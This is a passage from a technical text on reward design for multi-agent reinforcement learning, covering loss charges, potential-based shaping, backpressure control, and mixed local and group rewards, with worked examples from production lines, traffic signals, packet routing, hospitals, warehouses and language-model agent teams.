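With a charge of only half a point per unfinished item, the two plans in the labour example would tie at 6, so the reward would not favour the better one. A charge that is too high makes agents overcautious. Suppose both stages of a two-stage line have spare capacity, and an extra item has a 40% chance of being finished. With the exact charge, starting it earns 0.8 points on average. With a charge of 3 points, starting it loses 0.4 on average, so the agents would leave the capacity idle. The LineFlow agents that stopped production to avoid scrap costs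 had a similar problem.

The exact charge assigns zero value to a lost item, so it does not penalize the wasted material. A designer who wants the reward to account for that waste has to subtract the material's price separately.

### Which agent pays, and when

The charge corrects the sum, but agents that receive only their local rewards may still behave badly. Suppose the ninth of ten stages is charged all 9 points for each item lost after it, and 12% of the items it processes are lost later regardless of what it does. It earns 1 point per item but is charged 1.08 on average, so it maximizes its reward by stopping work, and the line then ships nothing.

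A better rule is for each stage that processed a lost item to give back its own point. If an item is lost after stage 9, each of the first nine stages loses 1 point, which still adds up to 9. If the line starts empty, every stage ends the period with one point per finished item, so no stage can gain by reducing output. However, early stages lose points for mistakes near the exit, which brings back some of the noise of a global reward.

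Deducting a point for each waiting item immediately would also remove the early signal, because the first stage would earn a point for processing an item and lose that point as soon as the item entered the buffer. Deducting the point only when an item is lost or the training run ends would preserve the signal.

### Potential-based shaping

These charges are a case of *potential-based reward shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. The designer gives every state s of the system a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the system moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

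F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. On the production line, let the real reward be n points per finished item, and let Φ be the number of points that unfinished items have earned so far. Without discounting, γ is 1. Processing an item at an early stage raises Φ by 1, so it earns 1 point. Finishing an item earns n points but lowers Φ by n − 1, which again leaves 1 point. Losing an item after stage j lowers Φ by j. The result is one point per stage with the loss charge.

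The extra rewards almost entirely cancel over a run of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In the total reward, every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. The starting potential is the same for all policies. The designer sets the final potential to zero, which has the same effect as penalizing agents for the items left waiting. Otherwise, agents could end the run with full buffers and keep the reward for filling them.

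With discounting, the formula also applies a small penalty for every step an item waits. On a two-stage line with a discount factor of 0.9 per hour, starting an item adds 0.9 points, each further hour of waiting subtracts 0.1, and finishing the item adds 1.

Shaping corrects the ranking in the drying example, where discounting made rushed work look better than careful work. With shaping, each finished item earns 2 points, discounted over the ten hours of drying, so careful work earns 2.09 points for its 3 finished items and rushed work earns 0.70 for its 1.

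*SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that the guarantee holds only if shaping and learning use the same discount factor. Most of its experiments used 1 for shaping and 0.95 for learning, and a test suggested that the difference hardly mattered there. But it can matter in other cases. If the rushed crew starts 6 items and 5 turn out to be ruined after drying, rushed work earns about 4.61 points and careful work only 4.05 with a factor of 1 for shaping and 0.9 for learning.

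A potential can also prevent agents from earning points for repeated work, because it depends on how far an item has progressed, not on how many passes it took. In the example with quick coats of paint, each finished bracket earns 2 points in total, however many coats it needs. Careful work then earns 12 points an hour, and quick work earns 10 instead of 15.

### What shaping preserves

For a single agent, shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains that shaping shifts the values of all actions in a given state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

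Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2011 that shaping also preserves the Nash equilibria among several agents, even if each has its own potential. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem, so shaping doesn't change its best response. On the production line, the potential for stage i can be the number of unfinished items that have passed stage i. If every stage's real reward is one point per finished item, this potential produces the rule under which each stage gives back its own point.

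*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) also proves a converse. If an extra reward does not have this form, there can be a game in which it changes the equilibria. The designer then has no general guarantee that the equilibria will stay the same, although a particular extra reward may still do no harm.

The guarantee covers the objective but not what agents learn in practice. In the earlier example, the team earned half as much when both agents chose b as when both chose a, but both choosing b remains an equilibrium under any potential. Shaping may make agents more or less likely to settle there, and *SAT-MARL* notes that it can improve or worsen performance. *ARMS* (2026), which designs shaping rewards automatically, reports outperforming standard potential-based shaping in several tasks where rewards are rare. Its experiments also suggest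 that more exploration keeps agents from settling too early on poor behaviour.

Potential-based shaping also preserves any flaw in the original objective. If the original reward is the group reward on the bracket line, agents will still do best by discarding brackets, whichever potential function is used.

Ng and colleagues suggested using the highest expected future reward from each state as its potential. The best action then has an average shaped reward of zero, and every worse action has a negative average, so an agent can judge an action almost immediately. They found that this sped up learning in a small grid world. On a real production line, the designer would already need to know the best policy to calculate this potential exactly, so they have to estimate it.

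The estimate may improve during training. *MARS-RA* (2026) estimates how much each agent contributes to a team's task and uses these changing scores as potentials. To keep the cancellation intact, it subtracts the potential that the previous state had when it occurred, even if the estimate has since changed. For bonuses that don't fit the shaping formula, a method called PIES gradually reduces them to zero, so that the agents finish training on the real reward.

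### Backpressure

A potential for a whole network can be hard to choose, because the value of sending a packet to a router depends on the traffic there. In 1992, Leandros Tassiulas and Anthony Ephremides proposed a rule for radio networks that needs only the lengths of neighbouring queues. This rule, known as *backpressure* or max pressure, later spread to production and road traffic, as Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*.

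Under backpressure, an agent sends items to the neighbour whose queue is shorter than its own by the largest amount. Suppose an agent has 8 packets waiting, and its two neighbours have 3 and 10. The differences are 5 and −2, so it sends to the neighbour with 3. If it could reach only the neighbour with 10, it would hold its packets. In a network with several destinations, each agent keeps a separate queue for each destination and compares it with its neighbours' queues for the same destination.

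If links have different speeds, the rule multiplies each difference in queue length by the link's speed. If the node has 8 packets, the neighbour with 3 packets has a pressure of 5. A second neighbour with 6 packets and a link four times as fast has a pressure of 2 × 4 = 8, so the node uses the faster link. When links interfere with each other, the network activates the set of non-interfering links with the highest total pressure.

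The same calculation can divide labour between stages. In the labour example, all 12 units can either start 12 items an hour or finish 4. Suppose 10 items are waiting to start and 9 are waiting between the stages. The pressure is (10 − 9) × 12 = 12 for starting items and 9 × 4 = 36 for finishing them, so all the labour goes to the second stage. With a reward of one point per processed item, it would go to the first stage, which processes more items an hour.

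### The capacity region and the stability theorem

The *capacity region* of a network is the set of all combinations of arrival rates that some schedule could handle. Suppose two conflicting streams at a crossing can each discharge 1,800 vehicles an hour while they have a green light, and that no time is lost in switching. Arrivals of 1,000 and 700 vehicles an hour need green for 94% of the time in total, so they are inside the region. Arrivals of 1,000 and 900 would need 106%, so no schedule could serve them.

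Cooperation can enlarge the region of demands that producers can meet without increasing their total capacity. *Dynamic Policies for Cooperative Networked Systems* (Iosifidis and Tassiulas, 2017) gives an example with two producers that make an average of 2 and 3 units per time step. On their own, they can meet demands of up to 2 and 3. If each can also serve the other's customers, they can meet any demands that add up to less than 5, such as 4 and 0.5.

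By the stability theorem, backpressure keeps the long-run average queue finite for any demand strictly inside the capacity region, even if the agents don't know the arrival rates. No policy can keep it finite for demand outside the region. If no items get lost, long-run throughput under backpressure therefore equals demand whenever demand leaves some spare capacity.

The proof tracks the sum of the squares of all queue lengths. Moving a packet from the queue of 8 to the queue of 3 lowers the sum of their squares from 64 + 9 = 73 to 49 + 16 = 65. Moving it to the queue of 10 instead would raise the sum for those two queues from 164 to 170. A transfer from a longer queue to a shorter one reduces the total more when the difference between them is larger, so backpressure chooses the transfers that reduce it most, apart from a bounded error.

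New arrivals push the sum up again. But if demand is strictly inside the region, some fixed schedule would let every queue send out slightly more than it receives on average. Under that schedule, the sum of squares would fall whenever the queues were long enough. Backpressure reduces the sum at least as much, up to the same kind of error, without knowing the schedule. As Al Asif and colleagues set out, this gives an inequality of the form

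expected change in the sum of squares ≤ k − ε × total queue length

where k is a constant and ε is positive and depends on the spare capacity. Over a long run, the average total queue can't exceed k/ε, because the sum of squares would otherwise become negative. With k = 100 and ε = 0.5, for example, the limit is 200 items.

### Underloaded stations with growing queues

A network can fail to keep up with arriving jobs even if every station has more capacity than it needs and works whenever it has jobs waiting. Lu and Kumar described an example in 1991. Each job goes through four activities, the first and last at station 1 and the two in between at station 2. Suppose one job arrives per hour, and the activities take an average of 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.6 hours. Each station then has 0.7 hours of work per hour, so it should be idle 30% of the time.

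Station 1 gives priority to activity 4, and station 2 gives priority to activity 2. Together, these priorities make the two stations take turns blocking each other. Station 1's priority looks sensible on its own because a finished job leaves each time the station completes activity 4.

Suppose 1,000 jobs are waiting for activity 1 and the rest of the network is empty. Station 1 passes jobs on much faster than station 2 can complete activity 2. Station 2 works only on activity 2 until that queue is empty, which takes 1,500 hours because new jobs keep arriving. By then, 2,500 jobs are waiting for activity 3, and station 1 has been mostly idle.

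Station 2 now sends these jobs back to station 1 for activity 4. Station 1 gives them priority and stops activity 1, so no new work reaches station 2. Finishing the 2,500 jobs takes another 1,500 hours. During that time 1,500 new jobs arrive, so the next cycle starts with 1,500 jobs instead of 1,000. The table treats the jobs as a steady flow.

| Hour | Waiting for activity 1 | Waiting for activity 3 |
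|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 5,250 | 0 | 3,750 |
| 7,500 | 2,250 | 0 |

The network finishes 2,500 jobs in the first 3,000 hours, or 0.83 per hour, although one arrives every hour. Each station works only 58% of the time. The priorities prevent activities 2 and 4 from running at the same time, so they behave as if they shared one station. Together they need 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 hours of work per hour, which is more than the time available. *A Hierarchical Approach to Robust Stability of Multiclass Queueing Networks* (2023) uses the same sum for a balanced version of the network, in which each job needs one unit of time at each station and fewer than one job arrives per unit of time on average. Its condition requires the mean times of activities 2 and 4 to add up to less than 1.

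Backpressure would avoid the cycle because station 2 would start activity 3 long before it finished activity 2. With 600 jobs waiting for activity 2, 120 for activity 3 and none for activity 4, the pressure is (600 − 120)/0.6 = 800 for activity 2 and (120 − 0)/0.1 = 1,200 for activity 3. Station 2 therefore sends work back to station 1 while station 1 still has time for it. Al Asif and colleagues credit Dai and Lin (2005) with extending the stability theorem to a broad class of processing networks, under certain assumptions about their structure.

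*Stability of Open Multiclass Queueing Networks via Fluid Models* (Dai, 2000) reports simulations of a related three-station network in which each job makes nine visits. The stations had workloads of 90%, 90% and 30%. With random arrival and service times, the average queues at the two busy stations grew to about 5,000 and 7,100 jobs over 100,000 time units. These two stations worked only about 77% of the time.

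In another version, all times were constant. When the network started empty, the average queues at the busy stations stayed below half a job and both stations worked exactly 90% of the time. When it started with two jobs waiting, the average queues grew to about 4,500 and 8,300 jobs. An engineer who tested only the empty start would not have seen that the priorities could fail.

### Pressure rewards for traffic signals

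Wongpiromsarn and colleagues (2012) and Varaiya (2013) independently adapted backpressure to traffic lights. For each movement through a crossing, such as going straight from the north, the controller takes the queue on the approach and subtracts the queues on the road ahead, weighted by the share of drivers who will join each one. It multiplies the result by the rate at which vehicles can pass on green. It then gives the green light to the combination of compatible movements with the highest total.

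Suppose 12 vehicles are waiting to go south. On the road ahead of them, 6 vehicles are queuing to go straight and 2 to turn. Three quarters of drivers go straight and the rest turn, so the weighted queue ahead is 5 and the difference is 7. If 9 vehicles are waiting to go east and the road ahead of them is empty, their difference is 9, so they go first even though their queue is shorter.

PressLight (2019) trains reinforcement learning agents to optimise the pressure at each crossing, according to *MTLight* (2024). This gives each agent a frequent local reward that also reflects the next road. MPLight (2020) also uses pressure in its reward. *Expression might be enough* (2021) lists two later methods from the same research group that both use pressure in the agents' observations. One rewards low pressure and the other rewards short queues. The paper called the method that rewards short queues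 the best reinforcement learning method of its time, so pressure can be useful information even when it is not the reward.

The stability theorem applies to the rule that serves the highest pressure at each moment, and does not automatically extend to an agent that learns to keep its pressure low. A crossing with 20 vehicles on the incoming roads and 20 on the outgoing roads has zero pressure, the same as an empty crossing, so an agent could lower its pressure by filling the road ahead.

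Adding up pressures across crossings can hide long queues. Suppose a street has three crossings, with queues of 5, 30 and 30 vehicles before them and free exit after the last. The pressures are −25, 0 and 30, which add up to 5. If the second and third queues were empty, the pressures would be 5, 0 and 0, with the same sum. Only the first queue affects the total because the others cancel. A group reward based on this sum would therefore give agents no reason to clear the two long queues. Adding up the absolute values instead would give 55 and 5, so the reward could distinguish the two situations.

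Recent tests of pressure-based control mostly vary how the controller measures traffic. Al Asif and colleagues report that Xu and colleagues (2025) estimated vehicle positions from detectors at the two ends of each road. Their controller performed almost as well as one that measured traffic continuously along the whole road. Tan and colleagues (2026) calculated pressure from the travel times of connected vehicles. In simulations, this generally reduced delays compared with other pressure-based controllers, but it worked less well when connected vehicles were few or unevenly distributed. Both controllers apply the pressure rule directly, so these results do not show how well pressure works as a reward. *Generalized Phase Pressure Control Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) is a more recent attempt to combine pressure with learning.

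Accounting for the queue on the next road does not always help. Smith and Mounce (2024) analysed a small network with two signals, where drivers chose their routes according to travel time. Including the queue ahead increased delays at one signal without reducing them at the other. Al Asif and colleagues caution that this result depends on the network, and that ignoring the road ahead can hurt performance in heavy congestion.

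### Long queues and delay

Backpressure guarantees finite queues, but they can be long. Iosifidis and Tassiulas prove an upper limit on the average backlog that is inversely proportional to the distance between demand and the edge of the capacity region. When producers can't switch products at every step, the limit also rises in proportion to the time between changes of plan. Actual backlogs may be much smaller than this limit.

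A long chain needs a queue at every node to create the pressure. For ten relays to forward packets at the same moment, each queue must be longer than the next, so the shortest possible queues are 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, for a total of 55 packets. If the chain delivers one packet per time step, each packet spends an average of 55 steps in it, compared with 10 if every relay forwarded packets immediately. With twenty relays, the shortest possible queues total 210 packets.

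The rule can also work poorly in light traffic. If a node has one packet and two neighbours with empty queues, the rule doesn't favour the neighbour closer to the destination, so the packet may wander. At a crossing, a single car on a side road may wait a long time because its queue never becomes long enough to get a green light. Wu and colleagues (2018) therefore based pressure on how long the first vehicle in each queue had spent in the network. This time keeps increasing even if no other car arrives.

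### Full roads and unrecorded losses

The original theorem assumes that every queue has unlimited room, but a road can fill up. Suppose 50 vehicles are waiting to enter a road that already holds 40, its maximum. The pressure is still 10, so this movement would get the green light before one with 8 vehicles waiting to enter an empty road. None of the 50 could move, and the green time would be wasted. *PDLight* (2020) raises the same objection to pressure as a reward and proposes a version that accounts for the road's capacity.

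One correction is to divide each queue by the number of vehicles its road can hold. If the approach can hold 100 vehicles, the blocked movement has a pressure of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the other movement goes first. But this favours short roads: a queue of 10 on a road that can hold 20 counts for more than a queue of 40 on a road that can hold 100. Gregoire and colleagues (2015) reduced this bias with a formula that treats all roads alike when traffic is light and gives extra weight to a road only as it fills up. Li and Jabari (2019) proved stability for a version with limited room on roads inside the network, though it still assumes unlimited room for vehicles waiting to enter.

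Unrecorded losses undermine both approaches. In the labour example, suppose the agents discard all 12 started items and the sensors detect only 40% of them. The agents are charged 4.8 points and keep 7.2, which is more than the 6 points they would get for finishing 3 items. Finishing is the better plan only if the sensors detect more than half of the discarded items. It is safer to treat an item as lost unless a scanner at the exit registers it within a set time. The agents then can't keep points by losing items out of sight, although the charge comes later and doesn't show where the loss occurred.

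Under backpressure, a node that drops packets receives more of them because its queue stays short. In the earlier example, the neighbour's queue may be only 3 because it has been discarding packets. If so, the node with 8 packets will keep sending to it, and all queues may stay short while throughput falls. Counting dropped packets as if they were still waiting would reduce the pressure towards that neighbour, but only if it reports the drops.

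## Mixing local and group-wide rewards

The loss charge and the backpressure rule both depend on accurate records of queues and losses. A common alternative that needs less bookkeeping is to give each agent a weighted sum of its local reward and a reward for a larger part of the system. How well this works depends on the weights and on what the second reward measures.

### Local, neighbourhood and system terms

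In its fullest form, the mixed reward of agent i has three terms:

rᵢ = a × (own reward) + b × (neighbours' rewards) + c × (system reward)

The agent's own reward responds to its latest action with little noise. The neighbourhood term covers effects on nearby agents, such as a full buffer or a blocked corridor, and adds noise from only those few agents. The system term also covers effects further away, but it tends to arrive late and be noisy.

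Many designs leave out the middle term. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Resource Orchestration in Cloud-Native Clusters*, Yao, Liu and Dai (2025) give each agent λ times its local reward plus (1 − λ) times a global reward. The global reward is the latest change in the estimated value of the system's state. Adding this mixture to a basic scheduler cut the average scheduling delay from 295 to 213 milliseconds. Yao, Liu and Dai don't report λ, so readers can't tell how much of the reward was local.

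*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes five agents that play a video game as a team, and calls the weight "team spirit". At 0, each agent receives only its own reward, and at 1, every agent receives the team's average. A low value early in training made the learning signal less noisy, so agents could first learn to fight individually.

However, the team's average is still a group reward. Changing the team spirit redistributes points between agents but leaves their total the same, so it cannot help if that total is the wrong objective.

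### A weight that reverses the choice

The bracket line shows how mixing in a group reward differs from mixing in throughput. Suppose the preparing agent can either work at full speed and discard the overflow, or lend its robot arm to the painter.

| Joint policy | Preparing agent's own points per hour | Average points of both agents | Throughput per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the overflow | 10 | 8 | 6 |
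| Lend the robot arm | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the designer mixes the agent's own points with the average, discarding earns more at every weight because it scores higher on both measures. If the designer instead gives the agent's own points a weight of w and throughput a weight of 1 − w, discarding earns 10w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + 4w, and lending the arm earns 7. The agent therefore prefers to lend the arm only if w is below 1/4, and at equal weights it prefers to discard, which earns 8.

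Let L be the extra local reward from the wasteful policy and G the extra throughput from the better one. The better policy earns more when w is below G/(L + G). Here L is 3 and G is 1.

This threshold changes with the equipment. If a faster machine let the agent prepare 16 brackets an hour while keeping the arm, w would have to be below 10%. The threshold also depends on the units. Counting throughput in boxes of ten brackets would lower the threshold on the original line from 25% to about 3%.

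A low local weight does not remove every incentive to waste. If the agent can't lend the arm, it can either discard the overflow and earn 6 + 4w, or pause while the rack is full and earn 6. Any positive local weight then favours discarding.

### Seven rewards for packet routing

Mao and colleagues compared seven rewards on three simulated networks, called Simple, Moderate and Complex. Traffic enters each network at one edge router and leaves at another. The agents are routers that decide what share of the traffic to send along each available path. A link's utilisation is its traffic divided by its capacity, and the goal is to minimise the highest utilisation in the network.

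This goal is closely related to throughput. The researchers assume that the network has enough capacity for all traffic, so every good policy delivers all of it and has the same throughput. The load on the busiest link shows how much more traffic the same routes can carry. At 80% load, traffic can grow by 25% before that link is full, and at 65%, it can grow by 54%.

Each reward uses 1 minus the highest utilisation in some set of links:

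- The *global* reward covers all links in the network.
- The *direct local* reward covers only the links that leave the router itself.
- The *basin local* reward covers every link that the router's traffic can reach.
- The *direct mixed* and *basin mixed* rewards add one of these local rewards to the global reward, with equal weights.
- The *direct adaptive* and *basin adaptive* rewards do the same but gradually reduce the weight of the local term during training.

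The table gives the share of ten training runs that converged, followed by the average utilisation of the busiest link.

| Reward | Simple | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 30%, 0.767 | 30%, 0.733 | 10%, 0.800 |
| Direct local | 50%, 0.800 | 40%, 0.725 | 30%, 0.750 |
| Basin local | 50%, 0.740 | 50%, 0.620 | 20%, 0.700 |
| Direct mixed | 60%, 0.767 | 50%, 0.640 | 50%, 0.720 |
| Basin mixed | 80%, 0.750 | 90%, 0.678 | 30%, 0.733 |
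| Direct adaptive | 70%, 0.700 | 70%, 0.671 | 60%, 0.733 |
| Basin adaptive | 90%, 0.729 | 90%, 0.725 | 50%, 0.650 |

The global reward measures exactly what the researchers want, but only 7 of its 30 runs converged. Each local reward converged in 12 runs. The plain mixtures converged in 16 runs with the direct term and 20 with the basin term, while the adaptive mixtures converged in 20 with the direct term and 23 with the basin term.

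With ten runs per setting, a single run changes a rate by ten percentage points. The basin mixtures beat the global reward by enough to be fairly convincing, but the advantage of adaptive over plain mixtures could easily be chance. Mao and colleagues call the experiments "preliminary". They add that other methods, which they don't describe, can raise convergence to almost 100% on all three networks.

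The link loads are less consistent. On the Moderate network, the basin local reward, which has no global term, had the lowest load, and the basin adaptive reward did barely better than the global reward. The loads are probably averages over converged runs only, since most of them match simple fractions whose denominator is the number of converged runs. If so, the global reward's 0.800 on the Complex network comes from a single run.

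### Links outside the agent's view

Mao and colleagues developed the mixed rewards by examining failed runs. On the Simple network, router E can send traffic to routers C and D either directly or through router F. In most of the failed runs, the link with the highest or lowest utilisation was one of the two links from F to C and D. E's direct local reward does not cover those links, and F is not a learning agent, so no router's direct reward depended on them.

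Suppose E's own three links are at 60% and the link from F to C is at 95%. E then sends some traffic directly to C instead of through F. Its own links are now at 70%, 60% and 50%, and the link from F to C drops to 75%.

| Reward for router E | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direct local | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Global, if no other link is busier | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Basin local | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Direct mixed | 0.45 | 0.55 |
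| Basin mixed | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The direct local reward penalises a change that relieves the busiest link. Adding the global reward corrects this, and the basin reward doesn't have the problem. Mao and colleagues suggest that the basin reward balances factoredness and learnability better. On the Complex network, however, the direct mixtures converged more often, which Mao and colleagues attribute to the network's symmetrical layout.

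They also tried a reward based on the average utilisation of all links. It had some effect, but they don't recommend it as a general method because it does not express the real goal. The average can hide an overloaded link, since three links at 10%, 10% and 100% have the same average as three at 40%.

### Fading out the local term

A permanent local term can change which policy is best. The adaptive rewards address this by reducing the term's weight towards zero, so that the agents' reward approaches the global reward, which is the real goal. On the bracket line, if the weight fell from 50% to zero, discarding would earn more reward at first, but lending the arm would earn more once the weight dropped below 25%. The local term could help the agents learn basic skills without determining the final policy, provided they still explored enough to abandon their earlier habits.

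Mao and colleagues found the adaptive rewards hard to tune. Their agents learn from a *replay buffer*, a store of past experiences that each include a situation, an action, its result and the reward. If the weight changes after an agent stores an experience, the stored reward is out of date. For example, with a global reward of 0.25 and a local reward of 0.40, the agent stores 0.65 when the local weight is 1. If the weight later falls to 0.5, the reward for that experience should be 0.45.

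Using a smaller buffer and lowering the weight more slowly reduces these mismatches, but it also slows learning and wastes data. The researchers therefore recommend the plain mixtures, which worked without changing any settings. A designer could avoid the outdated totals by storing the local and global rewards separately and combining them with the current weight, but the agent's value estimates would still have to adjust as the objective changes.

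### Joint and individual rewards

The low convergence of the global reward in packet routing does not mean that shared rewards are always harder to learn from. Peter Atrazhev and Petr Musilek tested this in Level-Based Foraging, a grid game in which agents have different levels and can pick up an item only if the combined level of the agents around it is high enough. Atrazhev (2023) reports the full results for seven algorithms in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Energy Coordination in Demand Response Methods*.

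Under the individual reward, only agents that helped collect an item earned points, while under the joint reward every agent received the sum of all points. The researchers tuned the algorithms separately for each reward and ran each combination ten times. The table covers a task in which two agents with a limited view must collect every item together. Its scores are averages over all of training, with a maximum of 1. MAA2C and MAPPO both train a critic that sees all agents' observations.

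| Algorithm | Individual reward | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| MAA2C | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| MAPPO | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| QMIX | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| VDN | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The same change of reward helped two algorithms and hurt the other two. Atrazhev argues that the individual rewards were more variable, which kept MAPPO from settling too early on a poor policy but made it harder for MAA2C's critic to learn. He concludes that designers should not treat joint rewards as the default for cooperative tasks. But in all four foraging tasks, the highest average score came from a joint reward, combined with either MAA2C or a version of it without the shared critic. The results therefore support choosing the reward and the algorithm together more than they support preferring individual rewards.

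Atrazhev repeated the comparison with agents that control the batteries of five houses. Even the "individual" reward was a mixture, because it added the savings of the agent's own house to the whole district's. MAA2C did better on peak demand with individual rewards, and MAPPO did better with joint ones. However, every trained controller raised the district's peak demand by at least 48% compared with having no batteries, while a fixed timetable lowered it slightly.

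One likely reason is that the reward formula replaced negative totals with zero. Suppose charging a battery costs 30 cents and discharging it later saves 25. The house loses 5 cents, but the agent's reward counts only the 25-cent saving, so the agent gains by charging and discharging as often as possible. The trained controllers did raise electricity costs by 20% to 38%. Because of this flaw, the experiment provides little evidence about how to share rewards.

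### Rewarding robots for leaving room

In warehouses, robots that pursue only their own goals often block each other. *Cooperative Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by adding a neighbourhood term to each robot's reward. Simply averaging the neighbours' actual rewards would make this term depend on the neighbours' own actions as well. If a neighbour ran into a wall, the robot would lose points for a collision it did not cause.

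Song and colleagues instead use the best reward each neighbour could still get after the robot's action:

new reward = (1 − α) × own reward + α × average over neighbours of their best possible reward

Suppose a robot can move up or right, and either move brings it closer to its goal with a penalty of 0.070. If it moves right, its neighbour can also advance with a penalty of 0.070. If it moves up, it blocks the neighbour, whose best option then carries a penalty of 0.075. With α = 1/2, the robot's reward is −0.0700 for moving right and −0.0725 for moving up, so it moves right and leaves the neighbour room. If the neighbour then hits a wall and receives a penalty of 0.5, the robot's reward does not change.

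The researchers prove that α = 1/2 makes a robot's own best choice also best for the group. In the proof, they treat all other robots as one perfectly coordinated agent and assume that none of them has reached its goal. They caution that 1/2 is not always the best value, and their tuning produced 0.1675.

With this reward, 64 robots on a 40 × 40 map needed an average of 151 steps to finish, compared with 180 for an existing method with the same network structure. On an 80 × 80 map with 128 robots, the average fell from 214 to 194 steps. The new reward may not account for the whole gain, because the robots also had several extra rounds of training while the researchers adjusted α.

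### Moving queues between hospital wards

A hospital department can shorten its own queue by sending patients to the next ward. Zhang, Hadfi and Ito (2026), in *Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Coordination for Hospital Patient Flow Optimization*, name this as the failure their reward should prevent. Each agent runs one department, where it can speed up discharges by up to 15% and limit how many patients it admits. Its reward has all three terms:

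- The local term penalises waiting patients, bed use above 85%, risky early discharges and extra staff costs, with a small bonus for shortening the queue.
- The neighbourhood term is 0.9 times the average local reward of connected departments.
- The global term penalises growth in the total delay across the hospital.

This reward may not prevent the failure. The local term subtracts one point for each waiting patient, so a ward with three neighbours raises its local reward by 1 if it moves a waiting patient to one of them. The average in its neighbourhood term falls by a third of a point, which is a loss of 0.3 after multiplying by 0.9. The global term does not change, because the patient is still waiting and the total delay grows as before. At equal weights, the ward gains 0.7 points for each step the patient waits elsewhere. The neighbourhood weight would have to be more than 3.3 times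 the local weight to remove this incentive. This calculation leaves out bed use and later effects. Zhang and colleagues do not state the weights, so readers can't check whether the neighbourhood weight was high enough relative to the local weight.

The researchers tested their method in a hospital simulation based on records of about 60,000 admissions, with demand raised by 25%. They compared it with independent agents that had neither the neighbourhood reward nor any information about their neighbours' behaviour. *Greedy* agents always take the action they rate highest, while the others choose at random according to learned probabilities.

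| Agents | Joint reward | Total delay over 4,000 hours of operation (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, greedy | −0.278 | 3,974 |
| Independent, greedy | −0.274 | 463,039 |
| Cooperative, random choice | −0.290 | 2,081 |
| Independent, random choice | −0.608 | 2,790 |

The two greedy versions had almost the same joint reward, although one had more than 100 times the delay of the other. If both rewards use the same formula, an engineer who compared only the rewards would have picked the version with far longer hospital queues. The gap in delay was much smaller when agents chose at random, so it depends heavily on how the trained agents select actions.

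The study doesn't show how much the three-level reward contributed, because its further tests removed communication, admission control, faster discharge and safety restrictions, but never a reward term. Zhang and colleagues also report delays and queues but not the number of patients treated. Departments can cut admissions to zero, so total delay could be low simply because fewer patients were admitted.

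### Choosing the weights

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, work out a threshold for a simple case. Two agents meet, and each can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b. Cooperating changes an agent's own reward by −c and the average reward of the pair by (b − c)/2. If the average has a weight of ω and the agent's own reward has the rest, cooperation pays when

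ω × (b − c)/2 ≥ (1 − ω) × c

With a benefit of 5, the average needs a weight of at least 33% if cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1, and at least 75% if it lowers it by 3. Averaging over ten agents instead of two would raise the first threshold from 33% to 71%, because each agent's effect on the average would be five times smaller. A weight that worked in a small trial can therefore be too low in a larger system, leaving the local term dominant.

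These thresholds describe incentives in a single meeting and don't fully predict what agents learn. Radke and colleagues found that agents sometimes learned to cooperate over many meetings even when the formula favoured selfishness. Their agents also earned over 30% more in some partly selfish or team-based settings than when everyone shared one reward.

Adding a cooperative term to the reward can also hurt performance. In *Cooperative EV Charging Assignment Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents assign electric cars to charging stations, and a bonus encourages them to balance the load. Agents trained with QMIX did better without the bonus. According to the paper, QMIX already uses the network's load during training, so the bonus only shifted the agents towards a slightly different goal.

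There is no general rule for choosing the weights. Mao and colleagues gave both terms a weight of 1. *MAS-OPD* (2026), which compares ways of training teams of language models, uses the same weight for the methods that combine a team reward with local ones. Song and colleagues settled on about one sixth for neighbours. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023) proposes that agents learn their weights instead of using fixed ones. The designer would then have to judge the weights by finished output, because a search for the highest mixed reward could favour whichever term gives the most points.

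*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* replaces the fixed weight with a map of which agents can affect each other, and how soon. An agent's action gets credit for another agent's reward only from the first moment it could have influenced that agent. If a bracket takes three steps to reach the painter, the preparing agent's action gets no credit for anything painted before the bracket arrives. The method is the same as training on the group reward when every agent immediately affects every other, and the same as training on local rewards when no agents interact.

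This removes noise without adding a weight to tune, but the designer must know the map or learn it from data. The agents still maximize the sum of all local rewards, so on the bracket line they would still learn to discard the overflow.

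## Teams of language-model agents and human reviewers

A team of language models can work like the bracket line, with one agent planning a program and others writing, testing and reviewing it. Engineers can easily measure each agent's success rate at its own step, but users receive only the programs that pass every step. A similar problem arises when programmers write code with AI tools and their colleagues have to review it.

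### A chain of four steps

Suppose each of the four agents passes on 90% of the items it receives and drops the rest. Of 100 items, 90 leave planning, 81 leave writing, about 73 leave testing and about 66 leave review. The average step score is 90%, but only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of items finish.

Ranking teams by their average pass rate can also put them in the wrong order. If three steps pass 99% of their items and the fourth passes 66%, the average rises to almost 91%, but only 64% of items finish. For any given average, the share of items that finish is highest when all steps have the same pass rate.

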